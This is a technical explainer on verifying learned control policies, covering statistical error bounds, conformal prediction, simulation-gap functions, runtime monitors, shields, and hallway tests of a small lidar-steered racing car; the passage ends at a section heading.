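However, transitions from the same run are rarely independent. Suppose the log covers 30 days, with one episode of 100 steps per day. On one day in 12, chosen at random, someone leaves the window open all day, and the model is wrong at every step. The chance that the window stays shut on all 30 days is (11/12)³⁰, or about 7%. The log then contains 3,000 transitions without a failure, and the formula seems to show a failure rate below 0.1%, even though the true rate is more than 8%.

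The independent unit in this log is the episode, so N is 30. The formula gives an upper bound of 10%, and solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 exactly gives 9.5%. We can be 95% confident that at most 9.5% of episodes contain a transition the model forbids. Lowering this bound to 1% would take about 300 episodes with no such transition, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million.

If an episode starts in the invariant and the model allows all its transitions, the solver's proof shows that the episode is safe. The probability of an unsafe episode is therefore also at most 9.5%. Thirty episodes without an accident would give the same bound without a model or proof, but a conformance check also measures how large the model's errors were, so it can reveal that the model came close to failing. It also tests the model separately from the policy. After retraining, we can prove the new policy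 safe with the same transition relation, but we still need evidence that the relation holds in the states the new policy visits.

### When the bound stops applying

The 9.5% applies to new episodes drawn from the same distribution as the logged ones. That distribution changes if the policy, the start states or the environment changes.

A new policy can lead the agent to states that are rare or missing in the training log. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut with a high reward. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has not seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange notes that current estimates of a model's error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state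 space. Neither assumption holds while the policy is still changing, and the training log mixes transitions from many policies. To bound the final policy's failure rate, we have to stop training and record new episodes.

Even if the policy stays the same, its environment may change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and driving customs, any of which can invalidate a guarantee calibrated on earlier traffic.

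We can sometimes adjust a bound on the failure rate to cover a new policy. If every kind of transition is at most ten times as common under the new policy as under the old one, the failure rate is at most ten times higher, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. But no such factor exists for a transition that never occurred under the old policy. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the states into small regions and computes a separate error bound for each one. The method assumes that a new policy changes how often the agent visits each state, but not how large the errors are there. It also assumes that errors have similar distributions at nearby states, and it enlarges each bound to allow for the remaining differences.

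### Why the same data cannot build and test a model

If an engineer sets ε to the largest error in the log, the inflated model allows every logged transition, so checking it against the same log can't reveal a failure. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about methods that choose the smallest error sets containing all measured outputs. The zero-failure bound applies only if the engineer fixes the model first and then tests it on episodes not used to build it.

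For example, the thermostat's training log contains no errors above 0.6 degrees, so the engineer sets ε to 0.6. The solver returns unsat, since the proof tolerates errors of up to one degree. The engineer then records 3,000 more independent transitions, and all of their errors are below 0.6 degrees. These transitions are a valid test because the engineer set ε before recording them. With 95% confidence, the model's error exceeds 0.6 degrees on less than 0.1% of transitions.

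But nobody opened the window during either recording. When someone opens it on a cold day, the room cools despite the heater and w is −1.5, which is outside the range the proof allows. The bound was correct for the room with its window shut. It would also have covered window openings if people had been free to open the window during the recordings and had rarely done so. But if the engineer kept the window shut to get clean data, we can't use the log to estimate how often people will open it.

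### Assuming that errors change smoothly

If a model's error can't change much between neighbouring states, we can bound the error everywhere by measuring it at enough states. Suppose we measure the thermostat model's error every 0.1 degrees, so that no temperature is more than 0.05 degrees from a measured one. If all measured errors are below 0.6 degrees and the error changes by at most 2 degrees per degree of temperature, the error is below 0.7 degrees everywhere in the range.

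Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, apply this idea to two descriptions of the same system. Let f be a simple mathematical model and g a detailed physics simulator. They sample states and actions so that every state is within a distance h of a sampled one, and every action within a distance k. They then train a small neural network G(s, a) so that its output is at least as large as the difference between f and g at every sampled pair. For each state variable, at any state and action in the range,

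|g(s, a) − f(s, a)| ≤ G(s, a) + L_G √(h² + k²) + Lₛh + Lₐk

L_G is a Lipschitz constant of the network, and Lₛ and Lₐ limit how fast the difference between f and g changes with the state and the action. The right-hand side is the *simulation-gap function*, which can replace the single ε in an inflated model so that the margin is wide only where the model is poor. Each comparison fixes the action, so a policy that switches suddenly between actions causes no difficulty.

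In one test, a controller designed using the simple model steered a four-wheeled robot into an obstacle in the simulator. After Sangeerth and Jagtap added the gap function to the model and designed a new controller, the robot reached its target. A simulated pendulum also left its permitted range under a controller designed using the simple model, but stayed within it under one designed with the gap function added.

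The correction for unsampled points can be large. For the robot, the network's values were at most 0.11 in one direction and 0.08 in the other. With the published constants, the remaining terms add about 0.2. The total is up to 0.3, which is as far as the robot can move in one step at full speed. Finer sampling would reduce the correction, but halving h and k requires about 16 times as many samples for a system with two state variables and two action variables. The Lipschitz constants Lₛ and Lₐ are also estimated from a finite sample. If the error rises steeply between two sampled points, for example where a wheel starts to slip, the estimate can be too low and the bound can be false.

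A physics simulator may also be random, so that the same state and action lead to different next states. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, bound the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average next state. They run the simulator n times for each sampled state and action, and fit a function b(s, a) that exceeds the average difference in these runs by at least d₁. Their gap function is

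G(s, a) = L·h + b(s, a) + d₂

Here L combines the Lipschitz constants of the model, the simulator's average and b. If V is a limit on the variance of the next state, the bound holds for each state variable with probability at least

1 − V/(d₁²n) − 2V/(d₂²n)

The test used a simulated TurtleBot. With a controller based on an earlier gap function that ignored randomness, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting position. With the new function it collided in none, and the paper reports a 95.95% guarantee. However, the formula gives only about 57% with the paper's values for V, d₁, d₂ and n, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. In any case, the guarantee concerns the average next state, and a single run can be far from the average. The 1,000 runs are better evidence of the collision risk. By the zero-failure bound, the probability of a collision from that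 starting position is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, at least in the simulator.

Neither study used a physical robot. Both treat the simulator as the real system and leave its errors for future work. Smoothness also helps only with variables included in the state. The thermostat's state is just the temperature, so even perfect measurements at every temperature would not reveal what happens with the window open.

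### Learned models with a measured average error

Some environments are too complicated for hand-written equations or a grid of samples. A video game played from screen images, for example, has far too many possible states. Researchers can instead train a *latent model*, a much smaller model whose states are groups of real ones, and verify the policy on that. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) point out that such a proof holds for the real environment only if the latent model comes with an error bound.

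In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025), the bound comes from recorded transitions. Let ℓ be the total variation between the real and the predicted next latent state, averaged over the states the policy visits in the long run. The policy's task is to reach a target without entering a bad state. Its *value* is the probability of success, but a success after t steps counts only as γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. On average over the same states, the true and the predicted value differ by at most

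γℓ/(1 − γ)

From the start of an episode, they differ by at most Hℓ/(1 − γ), where H is the average episode length. These bounds require that every episode eventually ends and restarts, and that the latent model identifies target and bad states correctly.

To estimate ℓ, Delgrange and colleagues note the probability that the latent model gave to each next state that actually occurred. They average these probabilities over N transitions and subtract the result from 1. This estimate can be too high, because it also counts randomness that the model predicts correctly. If the environment tosses a fair coin and the model says so, ℓ is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. Sampling error is a smaller problem. For any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true ℓ is less than the estimate plus t if

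N ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2t²)

For t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 15,000 transitions drawn from the policy's long-run distribution. Bounds of this form are called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) because the estimate is probably (with probability at least 1 − δ) close enough (within t).

The experiments used a grid world and the video game Doom, where the agent has to cross several rooms while avoiding adversaries. The agent had one trained policy for each direction in which it could leave a room, and a planner chose the direction. With γ = 0.99, the bounds on ℓ were between 0.48 and 0.78 in the grid world and between 0.32 and 0.48 in Doom. Even for ℓ = 0.32, the formula only limits the difference between the values to about 32. The values lie between 0 and 1, so this guarantees nothing. Limiting the difference to 0.1 would require an ℓ of about 0.001.

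The predictions were sometimes much better than the bounds suggest.

| Environment | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, 8 adversaries | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 adversaries | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 adversaries | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Grid world, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid world, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
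| Grid world, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

In Doom, the latent model remained fairly accurate even when the game had more adversaries than in training. In the grid world with nine rooms and three lives, it predicted a value more than 40 times the observed one. The observed values are low even where the agent often succeeds, because late successes add little to the value.

Delgrange and colleagues trained the agent from starting points anywhere in a room, but in the full task it enters through a door, so it visits different states and the measured ℓ may no longer apply. They proved that the guarantees carry over if the training in each room covers every state the agent visits there in the full task. The method also has to learn where the agent enters each room and add the error of that prediction to the bound. The new bound includes a constant that depends on how the distributions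 in training and in the full task differ.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses recorded errors to bound the next error with a chosen probability. It works for any error distribution, provided that the recorded and new trajectories are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent trajectories from the same source are exchangeable.

Suppose we have a finished thermostat model and record 99 more days, noting the largest error on each day. The largest error on the next day is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. With probability at least 95%, it is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded values. If that value is 0.55 degrees, a solver proof with ε = 0.55 covers the whole next day with probability at least 95%. In general, for n recorded values and an accepted failure rate α, the threshold is the value with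 rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 days we might have recorded, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Huang and colleagues calculate that with 100 recorded trajectories, the true probability of staying under the threshold is below 95% for 43.6% of possible recordings. To get a threshold that is high enough in 95% of recordings, they use the second-largest of the 100 values instead of the fifth-largest. This requires at least ln δ/ln(1 − α) trajectories, which rounds up to 59 for α = δ = 0.05. With 59, the threshold is the largest recorded value, and the calculation is the same as for the zero-failure bound: 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

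Huang and colleagues use such thresholds to compute sets that contain a system's whole trajectory with high probability. They fit a linear model to one group of trajectories, then use it to simulate each trajectory in a second group from its start state and recorded actions. A trajectory's score is its largest deviation from its simulation. The sets contain every state the model can reach, plus a margin set by the threshold. They compared this method with two simpler ones that calibrate the location of the states instead of the prediction error. The table shows how often new five-step trajectories stayed inside the sets, with a target of 95%.

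| Test trajectories | Calibrating prediction errors | Calibrating states, with a model | Calibrating states, without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the data | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Start states at the corners of the range | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Different controller | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts and extreme actions | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

All three methods met the target when nothing changed. After a change in start states or controller, the prediction errors stayed much the same because the fitted model was accurate and the random noise had not changed. But the states moved to places the recorded trajectories had seldom reached, and the simpler methods often failed. Their sets also had about a sixth of the volume. The good results in the first column are not guaranteed for other systems, because a strict guarantee for a new controller also needs a limit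 on the fitted model's error. Huang and colleagues leave obtaining that limit from data to future work.

A set that contains 95% of trajectories can still miss rare states far outside it, and these may be the unsafe ones. According to *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), high coverage implies that a set is close to the full range of reachable states only under further conditions on the geometry, the dynamics and the distribution of the samples. But covering every possibility can require a much larger set. Huang and colleagues compared their sets with those of a method that covers all noise within a known limit. The other method's sets had 2.6 times the volume for one kind of noise and about 47 million times the volume for another.

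Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, apply conformal prediction to learned policies. They train a neural network to predict the next state and use 1,000 recorded trajectories to find an error margin for each time step. For a given start state, they predict the whole run, add the margins and check that no state within them is unsafe. They repeat this for N random start states. If a share v of them passes, their theorem puts the probability of a safe run at no less than

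(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The square root accounts for having tested only N start states, and α accounts for errors outside the margins. The theorem assumes that the margins hold with probability 1 − α from every start state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over start states, so the margins could fail much more often from some of them. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α would avoid this assumption.

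Ma and colleagues trained their policies to keep the margins small and the predicted runs safe. On cart-pole, these policies had useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while policies from five other training methods had none beyond about 20 steps. On some drone tasks, two of the other methods did equally well, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still.

With their settings of α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000, the formula gives at most about 83%, even if every start state passes. Running the finished policy 2,000 times without a failure would support a much stronger claim, that the failure rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. The model-based calculation is still useful because it needs only start states for its 2,000 checks, and the training program can use its results to improve the policy before anyone runs it that many times.

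## Can a running agent detect that its model has stopped being accurate?

A *runtime monitor*, a check that runs alongside the agent, can detect changes that logs can't rule out in advance, such as someone opening the window. After each step, the monitor applies the conformance check from the previous section to the latest transition.

As with a logged episode, a run is safe so far if it started in the invariant, the proof covers every action and the model allows every transition that occurred, even if it excludes other steps the real system could have taken. But this guarantee lasts only until the first transition the model does not allow, as noted in *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016).

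### From a proof to a monitor

ModelPlex derives monitors from a model already proved safe. The proofs use *differential dynamic logic*, a language for systems that combine a controller's separate decisions with continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proofs, but Mitsch and Platzer note that other verification techniques could supply the safety proof.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a car that moves along a line. Its position p must stay above 0. The controller sets the velocity v directly and makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It may choose any velocity that satisfies

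p + Tv > 0

After t seconds the car is at p + tv. If v is negative, the position stays at or above p + Tv until the next decision, and p + Tv is above 0. If v is zero or positive, the position never falls. So p > 0 is an inductive invariant. With p = 10 metres and T = 2 seconds, the controller may choose −4 metres per second, which leaves the car at 2 metres or more, but not −6, which could take it to −2.

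This inequality is the *controller monitor*. Before an action takes effect, it checks whether the proof covers that action. It works for any controller, including a neural network whose weights nobody has examined. A separate *model monitor* checks after the step whether the car moved as the model assumes, by comparing the new position p⁺ with the old one.

| Monitor | When it runs | Check for the car |
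|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the action | p + Tv > 0 |
| Model monitor | After the step | p⁺ = p + vt and 0 ≤ t ≤ T |
| Prediction monitor | Before the action | p + T(v − d) > 0 |

Suppose the car starts at 10 metres with v = −4, and two seconds later it is at 1.5 metres instead of the predicted 2, perhaps because the road slopes. The controller monitor accepted the action, but the model monitor fails, even though the car is still safe. The model monitor also fails if the next decision comes late, because t is then greater than T.

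A model monitor has to determine whether any run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. Answering this directly would mean solving differential equations and trying out choices while the agent waits. ModelPlex does this work in advance, using a theorem prover to turn the question into a formula of plain arithmetic and prove that the formula is correct. The running system then only has to insert the measured numbers.

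Writing such formulas by hand is error-prone. Mitsch and Platzer use the example of a water tank whose controller resets a clock t to 0 at each decision. The monitor should check 0 ≤ t ≤ T because the clock keeps running after the reset, but someone writing the condition by hand could easily copy t = 0 from the controller.

### When the warning comes too late

A simpler monitor would check only the safety property, but it would raise an alarm only after the tank had overflowed. Checking the invariant can also be too late, because the proof no longer applies once the system has left the invariant. A model monitor can raise an alarm while the system is still in the invariant, but only after a step has deviated from the model. When the open window cooled the thermostat's room from 18.1 to 17.8 degrees, the mismatch and the broken rule appeared in the same reading.

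Mitsch and Platzer therefore add the *prediction monitor*. It assumes a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model before the next decision, and it accepts an action only if every deviation within that limit is safe. In the table, d is the maximum amount by which the car's actual velocity can fall below the chosen velocity. With d = 0.5, the prediction monitor rejects −4.8 at 10 metres, although the controller monitor alone would accept it. If an action passes the prediction monitor and the deviation stays within the limit, the system is still safe when the model monitor reports the mismatch. Without such a limit, no monitor can guarantee safety, because the first deviation could be arbitrarily large.

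The agent also needs an action that still works when the model is wrong. The usual choice is a fallback that the original proof covers, such as braking, but that proof relied on the same model. For example, a braking distance proved for a dry road does not hold on ice.

The thermostat example illustrates a complete solution. Suppose normal errors are at most 0.4 degrees, and an open window makes the room up to 1.3 degrees colder after each step than the model predicts. The ordinary heater cannot offset this cooling, so we add a second one that raises the temperature by another degree per step. The monitor turns it on when it measures an error above 0.4 degrees. With both heaters on, the room warms by at least 0.7 degrees per step, even with the window open.

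That is still too late for the original policy, because if the window opens when the room is at 20 degrees and the heater is off, the next temperature is 17.7. If we raise the switching temperature to 20.5, a room that starts between 19.1 and 21.9 degrees stays in that range in normal operation. The room is then no colder than 18.2 after the first step with the window open, and the second heater can take over. But if someone closes the window while both heaters are on at 20.4 degrees, the room can reach 22.4. The fallback therefore needs its own proof, which has to allow for the window closing again.

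### Shielding

When a controller monitor rejects an action, the agent needs another one. It can use a fixed fallback, or a *shield* can remove the forbidden actions and let the policy choose among the rest. For a neural network that scores every action, Prebet and colleagues describe taking the allowed action with the highest score. This keeps more of what the network has learned than a fixed fallback does, because the network's second choice may be both safe and useful. Programs that replace a rejected action with one of their own are also called shields.

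A solver can also check the controller monitor's condition in advance. If it proves that the network always chooses a velocity v satisfying p + Tv > 0 when p > 0, the controller monitor is unnecessary at runtime. The model monitor is still needed because the proof assumes that the agent moves as the model predicts.

Shields can slow an agent down. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested five policies that steer a simulated particle around obstacles. None had collided in 100 random trials, but a solver found inputs for which each would act unsafely. In a further test without a shield, collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%. The shield reduced them to zero and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking every action made the agent 31 to 40 times slower. They propose using the verifier Marabou beforehand to find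 regions of inputs where the policy is provably safe, and running the shield only outside those regions.

### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined both ModelPlex monitors with reinforcement learning. Their method, *justified speculative control*, works during training as well as afterwards. At each step:

1. The model monitor checks the last transition.
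2. If the transition fits the model, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If it does not fit, the agent may choose any action.
4. The training program uses the result to update the policy.

Fulton and Platzer proved that every state the agent visits is safe if the model describes the environment accurately. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, because it depends only on which actions the agent may choose.

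The third step is controversial. Fulton and Platzer argue that once the model is wrong, the proof gives no reason to prefer the actions it proved safe, so the agent may as well use what it has learned. But if the model is only slightly wrong, those actions are probably still safer than an arbitrary one. The method also checks only the most recent transition, so the restriction returns as soon as one transition matches the model again, even if the system no longer satisfies the invariant and the proof no longer covers any action.

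The experiments compared justified speculative control with ordinary Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action, on a simulated car that follows another. The trained policies were tested from 12,848 start states. In half of the tests, the simulator shifted the relative position of the cars by two units with 5% probability, which the model did not allow. The table gives the outcomes after 100,000 training steps.

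| Environment | Training method | Crashed | Lost the car ahead | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With random shifts | Justified speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With random shifts | Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all crashes, but the resulting policy lost the car ahead from 96% of the start states, so it was not much use as cruise control. When shifts occurred at half of all steps, crashes rose to 41. A variant that rewarded the agent for returning to states the model describes had 34 crashes. These numbers are too small to show what an agent should do after a mismatch, and the theorem covers none of these crashes.

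### Keeping several models

A mismatch is less dangerous if the agent already has alternative models. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all of them. After each step, it discards every candidate that does not allow the observed transition.

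Suppose the thermostat has two candidates, one for a closed window and one for a window that is open a crack.

| Candidate | Heat | Off | Heating is safe from | Off is safe from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | +1 | −1 | 18 to 21 | 19 to 22 |
| Open a crack | +0.4 | −1.6 | 18 to 21.6 | 19.6 to 22 |

While both candidate models remain, the agent may heat when the room is between 18 and 21 degrees and switch the heater off when it is between 19.6 and 22. If the agent heats at 19 degrees and the room reaches 20, it discards the second model and may then switch off at 19 degrees or above. If the room reaches only 19.4, it discards the first model. Heating at 19 degrees was safe under either model, so the delay in detecting the true one does no harm.

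Fulton and Platzer proved that this method is safe if one of the initial candidates is accurate. In every state, the agent must also have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining candidates, which gets harder as the designer adds more candidates. With only the original heater, no policy is safe when the window is wide open, so the wide-open window could not be a candidate.

The accurate candidate must also stay accurate. Suppose the agent has ruled out the open window and switches off at 19.2 degrees. If someone opens the window a crack, the room falls to 17.6. That transition contradicts the only remaining candidate, which leaves the list empty. Every action then counts as "safe under all candidates", so the published algorithm no longer restricts the agent.

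Designers can generate candidate models from one proved model, for example by adding a disturbance or letting a stationary obstacle move. The method adjusts the controller and the proof along with the equations. An active version of the algorithm favours actions for which the candidates predict different results. If every state has a safe action that distinguishes a wrong candidate from the accurate one, the probability of keeping the wrong one approaches zero.

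In a car-following test, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. It stayed the same within each episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, 204 fewer than justified speculative control. In another test, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian. The program restored the full list of candidate models between the two tasks. This helps when the environment changes at a known point, but not when it changes without warning.

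### Recomputing the shield

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) build a shield for a neural network by constructing a simpler controller that they can verify. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such controller applies the force −12.05η − 5.87ω. A constraint solver then looks for a polynomial E(s) that is positive in every unsafe state, is at most zero in every start state, and never increases during a step. The states with E(s) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant for the simple controller.

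If the solver finds no such polynomial, the program tries a smaller set of start states and adds controllers for the rest. Z3 checks whether the invariants together cover every start state. One version of the pendulum needed three controllers.

At runtime, the shield uses the model to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is in the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the simple controller acts, because the proof shows that its action keeps the system inside the invariant.

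Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. Seven of the networks never failed, and their shields never intervened. Each of the other eight failed between 8 and 371 times without a shield, and the shields prevented every failure. The shields added between 2% and 21% to the running time, far less than in the particle experiment. For the pendulum, 65 interventions prevented 60 failures. For an oscillator with 18 variables, the shield intervened 93,703 times, about a quarter of them unnecessarily.

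The degree of the polynomial invariant affects how often a shield intervenes. In another pendulum test, the shield intervened 40,542 times with degree 4 and 30,787 times with degree 8, because higher-degree polynomials can describe a larger safe region. With degree 2, the solver found no invariant within two hours. But higher-degree polynomials take longer to evaluate. For a self-driving car, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced interventions by only 4% and raised the overhead from 7% to 27%.

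None of this reveals whether the model is still accurate. If the model is wrong, the shield's prediction is wrong too. However, once someone supplies a new model, the program can build a new shield without retraining the network.

| Change | Failures without a shield | Interventions by the new shield | Time to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 seconds |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 seconds |
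| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 seconds |
| Self-driving: a new obstacle | 203 | 108,320 | 392 seconds |

Training these networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so building a new shield takes less time than training a new policy. But somebody must first notice the change and measure the longer pole. The agent also needs another way to stay safe during the four to ten minutes before the new shield is ready.

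### Relearning the model

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) describes VELM, a system that obtains the new model from data. VELM uses *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short mathematical formula, possibly containing sines and cosines, that fits the recorded transitions. It then widens each prediction by the formula's largest error on that data, which gives an inflated model like those described earlier.

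The rest of the method resembles that of Zhu and colleagues. VELM approximates the neural policy with a linear controller whose coefficients change at each time step, then uses the tool Flow* to compute the states this controller can reach in the learned model over the whole length of the task. If all of these states are safe, the shield keeps the neural policy within them. When a new run contains a transition outside the predicted range, VELM learns a new model and builds a new shield.

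Each new run tests the model on data that was not used to build it. But the program responds only after collecting the run, so it does not protect the agent during the run in which the mismatch occurs. The first policy has no shield because no model exists yet.

The guarantee is a probability. Suppose that in every state and for every action, the chance that the next state falls outside the predicted range is below δ_M. Then the state after t steps is safe with probability at least

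(1 − δ_M)ᵗ

This is 1 minus the earlier total-variation bound, with δ_M in place of ε, so it also weakens over long runs. Wang and Zhu assume that δ_M is small with enough data, but the condition also covers states not in the log.

On ten simulated tasks, VELM's policies after the first had almost no safety violations during training. Overall, VELM took 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that shields an agent using a learned neural model. VELM's shields changed between 1% and 49% of actions, depending on the task. The highest rate was on a simulated molecular network that starts close to its unsafe region, the only task on which VELM earned clearly less reward than an unshielded agent. Learning models took about 9% of the running time, and building shields took about 28%.

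### False alarms and hidden errors

A model monitor that requires observations to match predictions exactly would raise an alarm at almost every step of a physical system, so Mitsch and Platzer allow some deviation from the predicted value. The allowed deviation should be larger than ordinary errors but smaller than the largest error for which the proof still holds.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the agent responds. If the agent switches to a cautious fallback, it loses performance. In justified speculative control, a false alarm removes the restriction on actions, so a monitor that is too strict makes the agent less safe. When Prebet and colleagues applied the method to highway driving, mismatches between the model and the simulator would have disabled the shield in most states, so they had to relax the model monitor.

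Sensor error reduces the model error that the proof can tolerate and makes that error harder to measure. If a thermometer can be wrong by 0.2 degrees, the policy may heat at a true temperature of almost 20.2, and the proof tolerates an error of only 0.8 instead of 1. As in the log check, the calculated error can be off by 0.4, so the alarm must be set at 0.4 to catch every error above 0.8. But the true error on a sunny afternoon is 0.4, which the monitor may measure as 0.8, causing a false alarm. With a thermometer accurate to 0.1 degrees, the proof tolerates 0.9 and the calculated error is off by at most 0.2, so the alarm can be set at 0.7. Ordinary errors then measure at most 0.6, so the monitor catches every dangerous error without false alarms.

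Some errors never show up in the readings. If the thermometer hangs near the heater and always reads 1.5 degrees too high, the readings still rise and fall by one degree per step, exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor accepts every transition, even when the thermometer reads 19 and the room is at 17.5. A monitor also checks the system only when it takes a measurement. A water tank could overflow and drain again between two readings, and ruling this out requires a limit on how fast the real water level can change.

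## What happened when proofs were compared with simulators and real cars?

Two studies examined how learned drivers behaved outside the model used to verify them. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried to prove neural networks safe and then used them to drive a small racing car through a real hallway. Prebet and colleagues compared a proof about highway driving with the simulator in which the drivers had learned.

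Both studies used tools other than Z3. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a tool that rewrites a neural network as a system of differential equations with switching rules so that Flow* can analyse it. Prebet and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X for the motion of the cars and the network verifier NCubeV for the policy. If a verified car crashes and the tool made no mistake, the car did something that the model left out, and a Z3 proof using the same model would have missed it too.

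### A racing car steered by laser readings

The F1/10 car is a tenth the size of a real racing car. In this study it drove through hallways with 90-degree right turns, and its only sensor was a lidar scanner, which measures distances with laser rays. Ten times a second, the policy received 21 distances and chose a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side. The throttle stayed constant, which gave a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

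The model combines standard equations for how a car with front steering moves with a formula that predicts each laser reading from the car's position and the walls. If a wall is d metres away and a ray leaves at an angle φ from the shortest line to it, the reading is d/cos φ. For a wall 0.75 metres away, the reading is 4.32 metres at 80 degrees and 4.79 metres at 81 degrees. One degree of uncertainty in the car's heading can therefore leave a reading uncertain by almost half a metre, which makes it hard to compute tight ranges.

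Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. Verisig divided the strip into slices 0.5 centimetres wide and used narrower ones, down to 0.1 centimetres, if the proof failed. In the successful proofs, a slice took between 1 and 2.4 hours on average. Analysing the neural network took only about a tenth of this time, and analysing the car and its lidar took most of the rest. A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, but the largest policy that Verisig could mostly handle used 41. Two of that policy's 100 slices had not finished after 24 hours.

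The main comparison used twelve 21-ray networks, six trained with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a later, more stable variant. Verisig proved seven safe. Verisig ran out of time on four and crashed while checking the last, so these five results don't show that any network is unsafe.

### 240 runs in a real hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the model, but some of its surfaces reflected the laser. Each network drove ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is less strict than the 0.3-metre clearance in the proof. Of the 120 runs in each condition, 109 were safe with the surfaces covered and 76 with them uncovered.

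| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verified, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 2 verified, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 1 unverified, trained with TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 unverified, trained with DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

After the surfaces were uncovered, the seven verified networks' combined total fell from 64 to 47 safe runs out of 70. Almost the whole drop came from two networks, one with no safe runs out of ten and the other with two. The proofs for these two networks were as correct as the others, but they assumed a hallway without reflections.

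Ivanov and colleagues' counts show that verified networks were usually safe when the model was nearly right, as it was with the surfaces covered. The counts don't support their stronger claim that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance in that setting, because the unverified networks did just as well, with 45 safe runs out of 50. With the surfaces uncovered, the unverified networks were safe in 29 of 50 runs. The training algorithm mattered much more than verification, since TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 uncovered runs and DDPG networks in 22 of 60.

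The difficulty of the proof may have been a warning sign, though an unreliable one. The five verified TD3 networks passed with slices of 0.5 centimetres, while the two verified DDPG networks needed slices of 0.2 centimetres. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network needing narrower slices may be more sensitive to small input changes. But two DDPG networks that could not be verified even with the narrowest slices were safe in eight of ten uncovered runs.

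Ten runs per network are enough to distinguish a network that always crashes from one that rarely does, but not to make much finer distinctions. Ten safe runs out of ten are compatible with a crash rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The runs also used only one car, one sensor and one hallway, so they provide little evidence about other buildings.

### When a wall disappears

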